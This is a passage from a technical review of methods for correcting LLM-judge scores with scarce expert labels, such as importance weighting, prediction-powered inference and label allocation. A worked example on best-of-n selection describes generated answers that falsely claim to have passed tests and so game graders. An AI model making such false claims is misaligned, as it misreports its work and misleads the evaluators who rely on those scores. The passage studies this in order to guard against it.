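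When the audit fails, Landesberg and Narayan's rule is to refuse to report that system's average score or to refit the correction with labels from that system. They suggest 50 to 200 labels per system for the audit. A wrong correction can still pass. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.02, so the audit will usually miss a bias of 0.03. The audit also tests only the average error, so it can miss errors that cancel out across different kinds of answer.

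The paper argues that the ranking remained valid because the unhelpful system's corrected score, about 0.48, was still far below the others' 0.75. However, if 0.48 is the corrected score, the uncorrected score was 0.79, which would have ranked the worst system first. So either 0.48 is the uncorrected score, or the audit was needed to correct the ranking as well as the averages.

The uncorrected grader's scores on new answers ranked 91% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 94% for a correction that also used answer length. The correction mattered far more for the averages. The 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value. Intervals that corrected the grader but treated the correction as exact contained it 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the correction on resampled labels, with an adjustment for bias, raised this to about 95%. These figures leave out the unhelpful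 system, so they apply only where the correction still holds.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried reweighting the base system's old answers instead of generating new ones. They weighted each answer by its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the base system. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size for the three systems that differed from the base was 82% to 95% of the number of answers. Yet this method put only 47% of pairs in the right order, about the same as chance.

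Landesberg and Narayan's coverage diagnostic helps explain the failure. It takes the 90% of a new system's answers to which that system gives the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word). It then measures the share of old answers to which the new system gives at least the lowest probability in that group. They advise against reweighting when this share is below 70%, and it was 19% to 49% for the three changed systems. For the rerun of the base system it was 80% instead of the expected 90%, so inaccurate probabilities probably account for part of the shortfall.

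A grader's correction can still work when coverage by this measure is low. The larger Llama model had the lowest coverage, at 19%, but passed the audit. The old answers were a poor substitute for its own, yet the grader made the same average error on both.

Using a model to grade its own answers requires particular care. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini's corrected scores for its own code were 0.065 higher than those from unit tests.

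### Expert labels in a few fields

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is an example of uneven expert coverage. It contains 21,400 research questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover. The test set has 50 questions from each of 75 fields. The researchers recruited 31 experts, mostly PhD students, and list their fields as follows.

| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
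| Natural language processing | 15 |
| Computer vision | 6 |
| Biomedicine | 4 |
| Linguistics | 3 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Genetics, economics, psychology | 1 each |

The numbers add up to 33, perhaps because some people belong to two fields. Natural language processing and computer vision account for 21 of the 33 (64%), but for less than 3% of the test questions if each is one of the 75 fields. About 67 fields had no expert, so no importance weights could make the labels represent those fields.

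Yifei and colleagues checked a combined score against the experts' choices between pairs of answers. A language model compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and an answer gets 4 points each time the model prefers it. The answer also gets 0 to 4 points for each listed item it covers. These weights are fixed, so the study doesn't test weights fitted to labels. The combined score agreed with the experts 74% of the time, compared with 71% for direct comparison alone, while the experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The combined score did better than direct comparison in seven of the eight fields. Three of the eight fields had only one expert, so this is weak evidence about the eight fields, and it is no evidence about the other 67.

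The expert labels also covered answers from only two systems, both of which searched for papers and then wrote from the results. Yifei and colleagues then used the combined score to rank 18 systems, including some that carry out long searches and write reports.

### Selecting or training on the score

Choosing answers by their combined score also changes the mix of cases. Selection favours answers that the graders overrate, so an error that is rare in a random labelled set can become common among the selected answers. Selection can still work well, as it did for Weaver.

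For example, suppose graders E and F have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. True quality averages 60 with a variance of 3.2, and the combined error variance is 0.8. Suppose also that 1% of answers contain a flaw, such as a false claim to have passed a test, that adds 10 points to each grader's score without changing the answer's quality. For each question, a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest combined score.

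| Answers per question | Kept answers with the flaw | Average combined score | Average true quality | True quality if no answer had the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 63.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 68.5 | 61.8 | 64.0 |

Selecting from 100 answers instead of 10 raises the average score by almost 5 points but lowers the true quality. Labels collected before the selection are of little use for detecting this problem. The flaw adds only 0.1 points to the average error over random answers, and a random sample of 100 labeled answers has a 37% chance of including no flawed ones.

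Selection makes scores too high even without such a flaw. The highest-scoring of 100 unflawed answers averages a combined score of 65.0 but a true quality of 64.0, because high scores are partly due to errors that happened to raise them. Regression weights of 0.64 and 0.16 with a constant of 12 would give the correct average of 64.0, but only if the straight-line relation between scores and quality continues up to the highest scores. That is hard to check, because a random labelled set contains few answers with such high scores.

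Training on the selected answers could make the problem worse. If a model learned to include the flaw in 63% of its answers, a new set of ten would almost always contain at least one flawed answer, and selection would usually pick a flawed one.

Graders often reward features that a system can easily change, such as length. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word guideline, the average answer from one research system, Perplexity's sonar-deep-research, grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and the share of listed points covered rose from 76% to 85%. A longer answer can cover more points but may also be less focused. Expert-written answers on similar topics averaged 289 words. The labels don't show whether the experts would prefer the longer answers, because the experts judged only the two other systems.

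Labelling some of the selected answers gives a much better warning of the flaw than labelling random ones. In the example with 100 answers per question, if experts labelled 20 selected answers, about 13 would have the flaw.

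## Correcting for uneven coverage after the labels are collected

If experts have labelled too few cases in some region, the fit can count each of those labels more heavily. This method is called *importance weighting*. Suppose again that 90 of 100 labels are in software and 10 in biology, while the target cases are split evenly. The steps are:

1. Find each region's share of the target cases and its share of the labels.
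2. Divide the first share by the second. This gives an importance weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for each software label and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for each biology label.
3. Multiply the squared error on each labelled case by its importance weight.
4. Choose the grader weights that make the total as small as possible.

Multiplying by the importance weight, *p*r / *q*r, replaces each region's labelled share, *q*r, with its target share, *p*r. With many labels, this lowers grader E's weight from 0.74 to 0.50 and the error variance on the target cases from 1.54 to 1.25.

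The same importance weights correct an estimated average. For the grader that scored biology 0.2 too high, weighting raises the measured average error from 0.02 to the correct 0.10.

Importance weighting makes the results less precise, because ten biology labels now carry half of the total weight. The loss can be expressed as

effective sample size = (sum of importance weights)² / sum of squared importance weights

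which is 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²), or 36. If errors vary equally in both regions, a weighted average of 100 errors is only as precise as a plain average of 36. For errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.05. That is worth accepting here, because it removes a bias of 0.08.

Extra software labels would barely help. With 10 biology labels, the effective sample size stays below 40 however many software labels there are. With 99 software labels and 1 biology label, it is only 4.

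### Partial corrections

A weaker correction removes less bias but adds less variance. *Tempered* weights are importance weights raised to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. At a power of 0.5, the weights are 0.75 for software and 2.24 for biology. Biology then has 25% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 80. *Capped* weights are importance weights with an upper limit. With a cap of 2.5, biology has a third of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 62.

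The best amount of correction depends on how much the regions differ. Suppose a combined score is right on average in software but too high in biology, and its individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points in each region. The table shows the typical error in estimating the score's average bias over the target cases when we have 90 software labels and 10 biology labels.

| Bias in biology | No correction | Power of 0.5 | Full correction |
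|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.70 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 4 points | 2.19 | 1.95 | 2.50 |
| 8 points | 3.53 | 2.61 | 2.50 |

With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, full correction would also be best in the middle row, because the extra labels would reduce the variance but not the bias.

Nobody knows the size of the regional bias in advance. The importance-weighted cross-validation of Sugiyama and colleagues can select one power. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, instead average the fits from several powers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each fit gets a share of the average, and the shares are non-negative and sum to one. The method chooses the shares that minimise

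average squared gap between the averaged and fully corrected predictions + *φ* × average covariance of those two predictions

where both averages are over the target cases, and the covariance is the part caused by noise in the labels. The first term keeps the result close to the fully corrected fit, which has little bias in large samples. But that fit is also noisy, and the second term penalises the average for sharing its noise. With *φ* = 2, the total estimates the error on the target cases, apart from a constant. Zhang and colleagues also tried *φ* = log *n*, which penalises shared noise more when there are more than seven labels.

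The method needs the target cases' features but not their labels. It assumes that features and outcomes are related in the same way in the labeled and target cases, that the importance weights are bounded and accurately estimated, and that the noise has the same variance everywhere. If a linear formula can't describe the true relation, the method's error approaches that of the best possible average of the fits as the samples grow. If a linear formula is right and *φ* grows fast enough, the method gives nearly all of the share in the average to fits with little or no correction.

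Zhang and colleagues tested this on birth weights, not AI graders. They fitted predictions to births from 2016 and tested them on births from 2024. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured how much each method's mean squared error exceeded the best method's. The table gives the average gap in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
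| Averaged, *φ* = log *n* | 10.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| One power, chosen by cross-validation | 11.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| No correction | 11.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Capped weights | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Full correction | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Full correction did worse than no correction at every number of labels, and capping the correction weights at their 90th percentile barely helped. The differences are small in practical terms, because birth weights have a standard deviation of roughly half a kilogram, which is a variance of about 250 in these units. In the simulations, skipping correction worked well when labels were few and noisy, and stronger corrections did better as the noise fell.

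### Separate weights for each region

Even a perfect importance-weighted fit gives every region the same grader weights. For graders E and F, its error variance is at least 1.25 and averages about 1.3 with 100 labels. Fitting the regions separately gives an error variance of about 0.81 in software and 0.90 in biology, or 0.85 over the target cases. Separate fits don't need importance weights, because each one uses labels from the region where its grader weights will apply.

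This works if there are a few clear regions. For cases that differ in many ways, Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) propose a method in *Stratified Learning*. They divide the cases into five groups by estimated probability of being in the labelled set, and fit a separate model in each. If a group has too few labels, they add some from a neighbouring group, which adds a little bias but reduces the variance.

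Grouping is less sensitive than importance weighting to errors in very small probabilities. If an estimated probability changes from 2% to 1%, a weight based on its inverse doubles, but the case probably stays in the same group. However, cases that are equally likely to be labeled may need different grader weights. Biology and law cases could be grouped together because their coverage is equally poor, even if different graders are reliable in each subject.

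Ten biology labels are enough for E and F, but too few to fit free weights for many graders. The earlier formula for the extra error, *k* / (*n* − *k* − 1), gives these values for *n* = 10.

| Free weights | Extra error in biology |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 125% |
| 8 | 800% |

With ten free weights, the fit would usually match all ten labels exactly, including their noise, and would be almost useless for predicting new cases.

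### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between common weights and separate ones. It pulls each region's weights towards the common weights, much as ridge regression can pull weights towards equal ones. For each region, it minimises

sum of squared errors on the region's labels + *λ* × sum of (regional weight − common weight)²

The common weights can come from an importance-weighted fit to all the labels. A region with many labels can have weights that differ greatly from the common weights, while a region with no labels uses the common weights unchanged.

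The table shows the average error variance in biology for E and F with 10 biology labels and a common weight of 0.5 on E. In the first row, their biology error variances are 4 and 1, as before. In the second, they are 3 and 2, so the best weights are closer to the common ones. The last column uses the best possible amount of pooling.

| Best weight on E in biology | Common weights | Biology labels only | Partial pooling |
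|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

In the first row, the best pooling keeps 82% of the difference between the biology fit and the common weight. In the second, it keeps only 25%. The right share for a single weight is

true variance between regions / (true variance between regions + variance of the region's own fit)

With many regions, we can estimate this share from the labels. Suppose 20 regions have 10 labels each, and the fitted weight on E has a variance of 0.05 across regions. If noise in the fits accounts for 0.02 of this, the true variance is about 0.03, and each region should keep 0.03 / 0.05 = 60% of its difference from the common weight. A region with 40 labels would have a noise variance of about 0.004 and should keep 88%.

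With only two regions, the labels give almost no information about how much regions typically differ, so the choice depends on cross-validation or judgment. A simpler option is to use the same grader weights in every region but give each region its own constant. This requires estimating only one constant per region and removes regional bias, but it can't change which grader gets the most weight in a region.

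### Sharing information between averages

You can estimate a separate average for each region and still share other parts of the calculation across regions. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026), the tasks share a curve that converts grader scores into predicted labels. A version listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits "& Social Science Research" from the title.

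The study tested whether language models answer election questions differently when users mention their race or party. Each of its 72 tasks compared 186 pairs of answers from one model under two versions of the prompt. GPT-5 mini scored how similar in meaning the two answers in each pair were. For 40 pairs per task, the label was the average of about five ratings from paid survey participants, who were not experts.

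For each task, the method fits a rising curve to the 2,840 labels from the other 71 tasks. It converts the task's scores with this curve, then uses PPI and the task's own 40 labels to correct the average of the converted scores. If the curve fits the task poorly, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, provided the PPI weight is fixed.

The curve has to be nonlinear to help. Emmenegger and colleagues proved that a shared straight-line conversion gains nothing in large samples if each task also has its own fitted PPI++ weight, because a straight line doesn't change the correlation between scores and labels, and PPI++ already finds the best scale. If a straight line explains 50% of the variance in the labels and the best curve explains 60%, the curve reduces the variance of the estimated average by a fifth, from 50% to 40% of the variance from labels alone.

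On the human data, the shared curve gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. But every method used a PPI weight of 1, because choosing the weight from so few labels had made intervals too narrow in an earlier test, where GPT-5 mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o mini was the grader. With a fixed weight, a straight-line conversion can also help, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the curve's bend. In the earlier test, the shared curve had the lowest error even with a weight chosen separately for each task. A second version of the method, which mixes the shared curve with one fitted to the task's own labels, did better in simulations where the tasks differed greatly.

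Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, share a setting that controls how far to trust the predictions. Their method first makes a PPI++ estimate for each region, then calculates

final estimate = *s* × PPI++ estimate + (1 − *s*) × average prediction on unlabelled cases

with *s* = *ω* / (*ω* + variance of the PPI++ estimate). All regions share *ω*, which the method chooses by minimising an estimate of the total squared error. If the predictions are usually right on average, *ω* is small and the final estimates stay close to them. Regions with less precise PPI++ estimates also move further towards the predictions.

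They tested it on many separate averages of Amazon reviews, with 20% of the data labeled in each. The predictions came from either a basic version of BERT, an older language model, or one tuned for the task. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths.

| Method | Basic BERT | Tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Average prediction alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 10.6 | 6.3 |
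| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The method had the lowest total error with both versions of BERT, but it didn't improve every average. Its estimates were closer to the truth than those from labels alone for 71% of the averages with basic BERT and 81% with tuned BERT.

Shrinkage can pull a region with an unusual grader bias towards the wrong value. Suppose a region's PPI++ estimate has a variance of 4 and *ω* is 12, so *s* is 0.75. If the grader scores that region 20 points too high, the final estimate will be about 5 points too high. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid this bias by keeping each task's own full correction, and they note that reliable intervals are harder to obtain after shrinkage.

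### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust* estimation combines importance weighting with a prediction of the missing labels. For *N* target cases, some of which have labels, the estimated average is

average prediction over all cases + (1 / *N*) × sum over labelled cases of (label − prediction) / labelling probability

The prediction can be a combined score or a regression that also uses the region. Suppose experts label 90 of 5,000 software answers and 10 of 5,000 biology answers. The labelling probabilities are 1.8% and 0.2%, so each software label stands for about 56 answers and each biology label for 500.

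The estimate is right on average if either the labelling probabilities or the predictions are right. With correct probabilities, the weighted errors show how far off the predictions are over all the cases. If the predictions are right on average in every region, label minus prediction averages zero there, so wrong probabilities do no harm. If both are wrong, then

bias = sum over regions of *p*r × (true / assumed probability − 1) × (average label − average prediction)

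For the grader that scores biology 0.2 too high, assuming a 1% labelling probability everywhere gives a bias of 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) × (−0.2) = 0.08, the same as with ordinary PPI. Because the errors in the labelling probability and the predictions are multiplied together, small errors in both produce a much smaller bias. If the assumed probability in biology is a quarter too high and the predictions there are 0.05 too high, the bias is 0.5 × (0.8 − 1) × (−0.05) = 0.005.

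Sometimes the labelled cases come from an older pool with a different mix, and experts labelled that pool unevenly too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows that the corrections for these two problems multiply. Suppose the older pool was 80% software and 20% biology, and the new cases are split evenly. The importance weights for the change of pool are 0.625 for software and 2.5 for biology. If experts labelled 2% of the old software answers and 1% of the biology ones, these weights are multiplied by 50 and 100 respectively. Each software label then has a weight of about 31, and each biology label has a weight of 250.

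Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust estimator to predict a model's average error on new cases. On hospital records, it tracked the true error better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, it estimates error on the target mix, so an evaluator could also use it to compare sets of grader weights.

### When the labels can't support a correction

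All these corrections depend on overlap. Ulichney and Coston require every kind of case in the older pool to have a labelling probability above some positive minimum, and the importance weights between the pools to stay below some fixed limit. If one pool supplies both the labels and the target cases, the first condition is enough. If no biology cases have labels, importance weighting has none to count more heavily, partial pooling gives biology the common weights, and a doubly robust estimate for biology relies entirely on its predictions.

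The chance that an item gets a label must also depend only on recorded features, not on something like unrecorded user complaints. Ulichney and Coston point out that there is no way to test this condition directly with the available data. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) used housing price data in which labels were missing for unrecorded reasons. Every method they tested gave biased estimates, including one that used only the labels.

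Without overlap, it's still possible to calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and any stated assumptions. Suppose the target cases are 6,000 software answers and 4,000 biology answers, and experts labelled only software. The corrected estimate is that 80% of the software answers are right. Biology accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy is between

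0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 0% = 48% and 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88%.

Suppose the graders' combined estimate of biology accuracy is 70%. Assuming that estimate is off by at most 10 points narrows the range to 72–80%. If the software estimate has a standard error of 3 points, a 95% interval extends the range by about 3.5 points at each end, to 68.5–83.5%.

A *sensitivity analysis* finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the system needs an overall accuracy of 75%. If the graders' figure for biology is correct, overall accuracy is 76%, but if that figure is more than 2.5 points too high, the system fails. The gaps METR measured between automated tests and human reviewers varied by far more than 2.5 points across software projects, so the untested biology figure could easily be that far off.

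The same approach works when answers were chosen for labelling for reasons nobody recorded. Suppose 60% of the labelled answers in a region are right. If wrong answers were twice as likely to be labelled as right ones, the true share of right answers in the region would be 75%. If right answers were twice as likely to be labelled, it would be 43%. An evaluator who thinks the difference is no more than a factor of two can report a range of 43% to 75%, before allowing for sampling error.

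When the range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator can omit the figure for the unlabelled region. In the example, the evaluator would publish the 80% figure for software and state that it covers only 60% of the target cases.

If biology answers still need scores, someone has to choose grader weights without any biology labels. The software weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an error variance of 0.8 if E and F are as accurate in biology as in software, but 2.6 if their accuracies are swapped. Equal weights give 1.25 in both cases, so they are safer unless there is good evidence that the graders make similar errors in both fields.

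## Choosing which cases the experts label

An evaluator who hasn't yet collected the expert labels can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the cases well. There are three basic ways to select them.

*Simple random sampling* gives every target case the same chance of being labeled. With 100 labels for 6,000 software and 4,000 biology answers, biology gets 40 labels on average, and usually between 30 and 50. A region with 3% of the cases would get no labels about 5% of the time.

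*Stratified sampling* fixes the number of labels in each region and draws cases at random within each one. The evaluator then weights each region's result by its target share. This removes the chance imbalance between regions and lets the evaluator give a small region more labels than its share.

*Unequal-probability sampling* gives each case its own chance of being labeled, such as 20% if the graders disagree about it and 1% if they agree. A labeled case that had a 20% chance then counts as 5 cases, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100.

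The evaluator has to record these probabilities when drawing the cases, because they can't be worked out from the labelled cases alone, and wrong guesses bring back the bias. Every case must have some chance of being drawn. The probabilities also depend on which of the drawn cases the experts skip. If they skip half of the answers drawn with a 20% chance, the real chance is 10%, and each of those labels should stand for 10 cases.

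### How many labels each region should get

Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate an average. Let *p*r be region r's share of the target cases, *n*r its number of labels, and *s*r the spread of the error that remains there, which is the standard deviation of label minus weighted grader score. With many unlabelled cases, the variance of the estimate is

sum over regions of *p*r² × *s*r² / *n*r

One more label in a region reduces this by about *p*r² × *s*r² / *n*r². At the best allocation the reduction is the same in every region, because otherwise moving a label would help. The number of labels should therefore be proportional to

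*p*r × *s*r

which statisticians call *Neyman allocation*. Suppose software and biology have equal target shares, with spreads of 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Biology should then get three times as many labels.

| Software labels | Biology labels | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 0.0016 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0020 | 0.045 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.0037 | 0.061 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.0091 | 0.095 |

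The best allocation has a variance 20% below that of an even split, but swapping the two regions' shares gives a variance 87% above it. Departing from an even split is therefore worthwhile here only with good evidence about the spreads. If labels cost more in some regions, the best number of labels in each region is proportional to *p*r × *s*r divided by the square root of the cost per label. If biology labels cost four times as much as software labels, the best ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 biology labels per software label.

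*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that Neyman allocation helps most when the grader predicts human ratings well in some regions and badly in others. If labels vary equally in two regions of equal size and the grader's *R*² is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 20% compared with an even split. If the *R*² values are 0.5 and 0.3, the reduction is less than 1%.

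### Stratified PPI

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to PPI. The method makes a separate PPI estimate in each region, with its own weight on the grader, and then averages the estimates in proportion to the regions' target shares.

Stratifying helps even when every region gets its proportional share of the labels. Suppose the earlier grader, which scored biology 0.2 too high, has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both regions. In ordinary PPI with a weight of 1, the difference in bias between regions adds 0.01 to the noise variance of 0.04. Stratified PPI corrects each region separately, so only the 0.04 remains, and 80 labels give the same precision as 100. Fisch and colleagues proved that in large samples, stratifying in this way never raises the variance.

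The spreads needed for Neyman allocation are unknown before the experts start, so Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the grader's stated confidence. A pass/fail label has a variance of 0.25 if the grader gives the answer a 50% chance of being right, and 0.09 if it gives a 90% chance. If the stated confidence is wrong, the final estimate loses precision but doesn't become biased.

The tests of the method covered summaries, answers with cited evidence and photographs of galaxies. Each region was one of ten groups of cases with similar grader scores. For the summaries, 300 human labels with a grader gave an interval about as narrow as 600 labels without one. Ordinary PPI++ made the intervals for the summaries up to about 10% narrower than labels alone did, and the stratified version made them up to about 20% narrower. The guarantees for these intervals hold only in large samples, and the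 method needs labels drawn by region from the start.

### Tests of unequal allocation

Several later papers apply similar allocations to other problems. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) divides a budget among survey questions before anyone has answered them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) allocates labels according to the error that remains after PPI++ sets its weight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries proportional and confidence-based allocation with a maximum-likelihood estimate.

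Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough comparison in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took cases that people had already judged, revealed a quarter of the labels and measured how well each method estimated the average of all the labels. Three of the four datasets contained preferences between answers. The fourth, AttributedQA, contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems, with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

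Their simple baseline uses the grader scores only to divide the cases into ten groups. It labels the same share of each group and averages the human labels, weighting by group size. Without these groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for at least ten of the AttributedQA systems. With the groups, the best possible linear correction from the scores reduced the error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

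Allocating labels by the grader's confidence was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the worst result, the grader gave the top group scores close to 1, but only 77% of those answers had proper support. The allocation cut that group from 25 labels to 5, even though its human labels varied a lot. Moving the grader's probabilities closer to 50% reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme raised it in 26.

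Experts can also find the spreads by first labeling a few cases in each region. But if those first labels decide how many more a region gets, a plain average of all its labels can be biased. Suppose 90% of a region's answers are right. Experts label five and stop if all five are right, and otherwise label 20 more. They stop early 59% of the time, with an estimate of 100%. Across both outcomes, the estimate averages 94.7% instead of 90%.

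Liu and colleagues found that allocations learned from at least a fifth of the labels did worse than confidence-based ones on all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better than using confidence alone on 17 of them, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Better estimates for most systems don't guarantee a better ranking. With 100 labels per system, confidence-based allocation misidentified the best system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation across five to ten score groups, or fewer if the budget is small. One of their datasets already had four task groups, so dividing each into ten score groups made 40 regions. With 100 labels, 30 of those regions got only two labels each.

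### Labelling the uncertain cases

A region can be as small as a single case. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) choose a labelling probability for each case and the number of cases to score. They use the doubly robust estimate, with the grader score as the prediction.

If every case has the same labelling probability, the best one is

√(grader cost / label cost × grader's mean squared error / (variance of labels − grader's mean squared error))

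or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose a grader score costs a hundredth as much as a label, the labels have a variance of 0.25, and the grader's mean squared error is 0.10. Experts should then label about 8% of the cases. A budget worth 100 labels pays for scoring about 1,090 cases and labelling 89 of them. The variance is 0.0013, about half of what 100 labels alone would give.

If the grader's error varies from case to case, the best probability of labelling a case is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it, capped at 1. This is Neyman allocation applied to single cases. In the example with spreads of 0.2 for software and 0.6 for biology, a biology answer would be three times as likely to get a label as a software answer.

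Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. A small language model was the grader, and the trusted label was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a human judgment. They took the rule's settings from comparisons between other models. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required with trusted labels alone. The gains were smaller when they had to use 200 labels to find the settings.

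Most of this gain didn't depend on choosing uncertain cases. Giving every case the same probability of being labelled did almost as well on the full set of comparisons, and also on AttributedQA, where the labels were human. Choosing by uncertainty helped more on a subset containing only the quarter of comparisons with the highest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the lowest. The rule often did much better when it used each case's true error instead of its estimated uncertainty, so the main limitation is the quality of the estimates.

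Overconfidence is especially harmful because the doubly robust formula divides each labelled case's error by its labelling probability. Suppose a grader confidently passes a wrong answer that has a 1% chance of being labelled. If an expert labels it, the sum changes by 100, which moves the estimate over 10,000 scored answers by one percentage point. With a 10% chance, the label would move the estimate by a tenth of a point.

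The grouped average is also hard to beat here. Liu and colleagues tested a method designed to cope with bad uncertainty estimates. The method worked better with uncertain cases than with randomly chosen ones for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. But the full method beat the grouped average for only four systems, and it went over its label budget in about 48% of runs.

Labelling more of the uncertain cases can do more harm than good if the estimate isn't corrected for unequal probabilities. Suppose a grader passes every answer. It is confident about 80% of them, of which 5% are wrong, and unsure about the other 20%, of which 40% are wrong. Overall, 12% are wrong. With 100 labels, Neyman allocation assigns 64 to the confident group and 36 to the unsure group, which reduces the standard error from 3.2 points with random sampling to 2.7. But treating those 100 labels as a random sample would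 give an estimate of 17.6% wrong on average, and that bias of 5.6 points is far larger than the 0.5-point reduction in standard error.

### Labels for learning the weights

An allocation that is best for estimating an average can be poor for fitting grader weights. Suppose the graders' reliabilities differ between regions, so each region needs its own *k* weights. Fitting them adds an error of about *k* × *s*r² / *n*r in region r, and this affects a share *p*r of the target cases. The total is lowest when the number of labels is proportional to

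√*p*r × *s*r

The square root gives small regions more labels. If 90% of the target cases are in software and 10% in biology, with equal spreads, the best split of 100 labels is 90 software and 10 biology for estimating the average, but 75 and 25 for fitting the weights. With three free weights, going from 10 to 25 biology labels cuts the extra error in biology from 50% to 14% and raises the extra error in software only from 3.5% to 4.2%.

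Within a region, the cases where the graders disagree are the most useful for setting the weights, as the earlier examples with E and F showed. A label on a case where they agree still helps estimate the average, because it reveals any error both graders made.

In the eighth of answers where E's and F's scores differ most, the squared difference averages about 20, compared with 5 over all answers, so 50 labels from that eighth determine the weight as precisely as 200 random ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, these labels are no better than random ones for estimating the average, because at the best weights the combined error is just as large when the graders agree as when they disagree.

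Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a labelling rule for regression coefficients, though they tested only averages. The rule multiplies the expected size of the error on a case by a factor that is larger for cases with unusual inputs. For E and F, that factor is the size of the gap between their scores.

Labelling only disagreements can still bias the graders' weights, as the earlier example of a grader with rare large errors showed, and it can't reveal mistakes that all the graders share. A safer design picks half of the cases to label at random from all the target cases and the other half by disagreement. No importance weight can then exceed 2, so the effective sample size is at least about half the number of labels.

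### Experts who know only one field

Some questions cross several fields, so no single expert can answer them. A heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's disease but be sure it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such "not this answer" labels.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the evaluator picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has an ordinary label. Otherwise, the evaluator can rule out only the answer in that specialist's field.

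Because the choice is random, a ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. If the AI system is wrong, its answer is therefore the ruled-out one with probability 1 / (*K* − 1). Let *q* be the share of these questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer. Then

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

is right on average. With four possible answers and a *q* of 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

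These labels carry less information than ordinary ones. It takes 1 + (*K* − 2) / accuracy of them to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is 3.9 labels in this example, and 71 with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%.

On average, a quarter of the specialists in the example will say yes, so 100 questions give about 25 ordinary labels and 75 "not this answer" labels. Yin and colleagues weight the two estimates in inverse proportion to their variances, which minimizes the variance of the combined estimate when the errors are uncorrelated. Here the ordinary labels get a weight of 0.56.

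| Labels for 100 questions | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 25 ordinary | 9.2 |
| 75 "not this answer" | 10.4 |
| Both | 6.9 |
| 100 ordinary | 4.6 |

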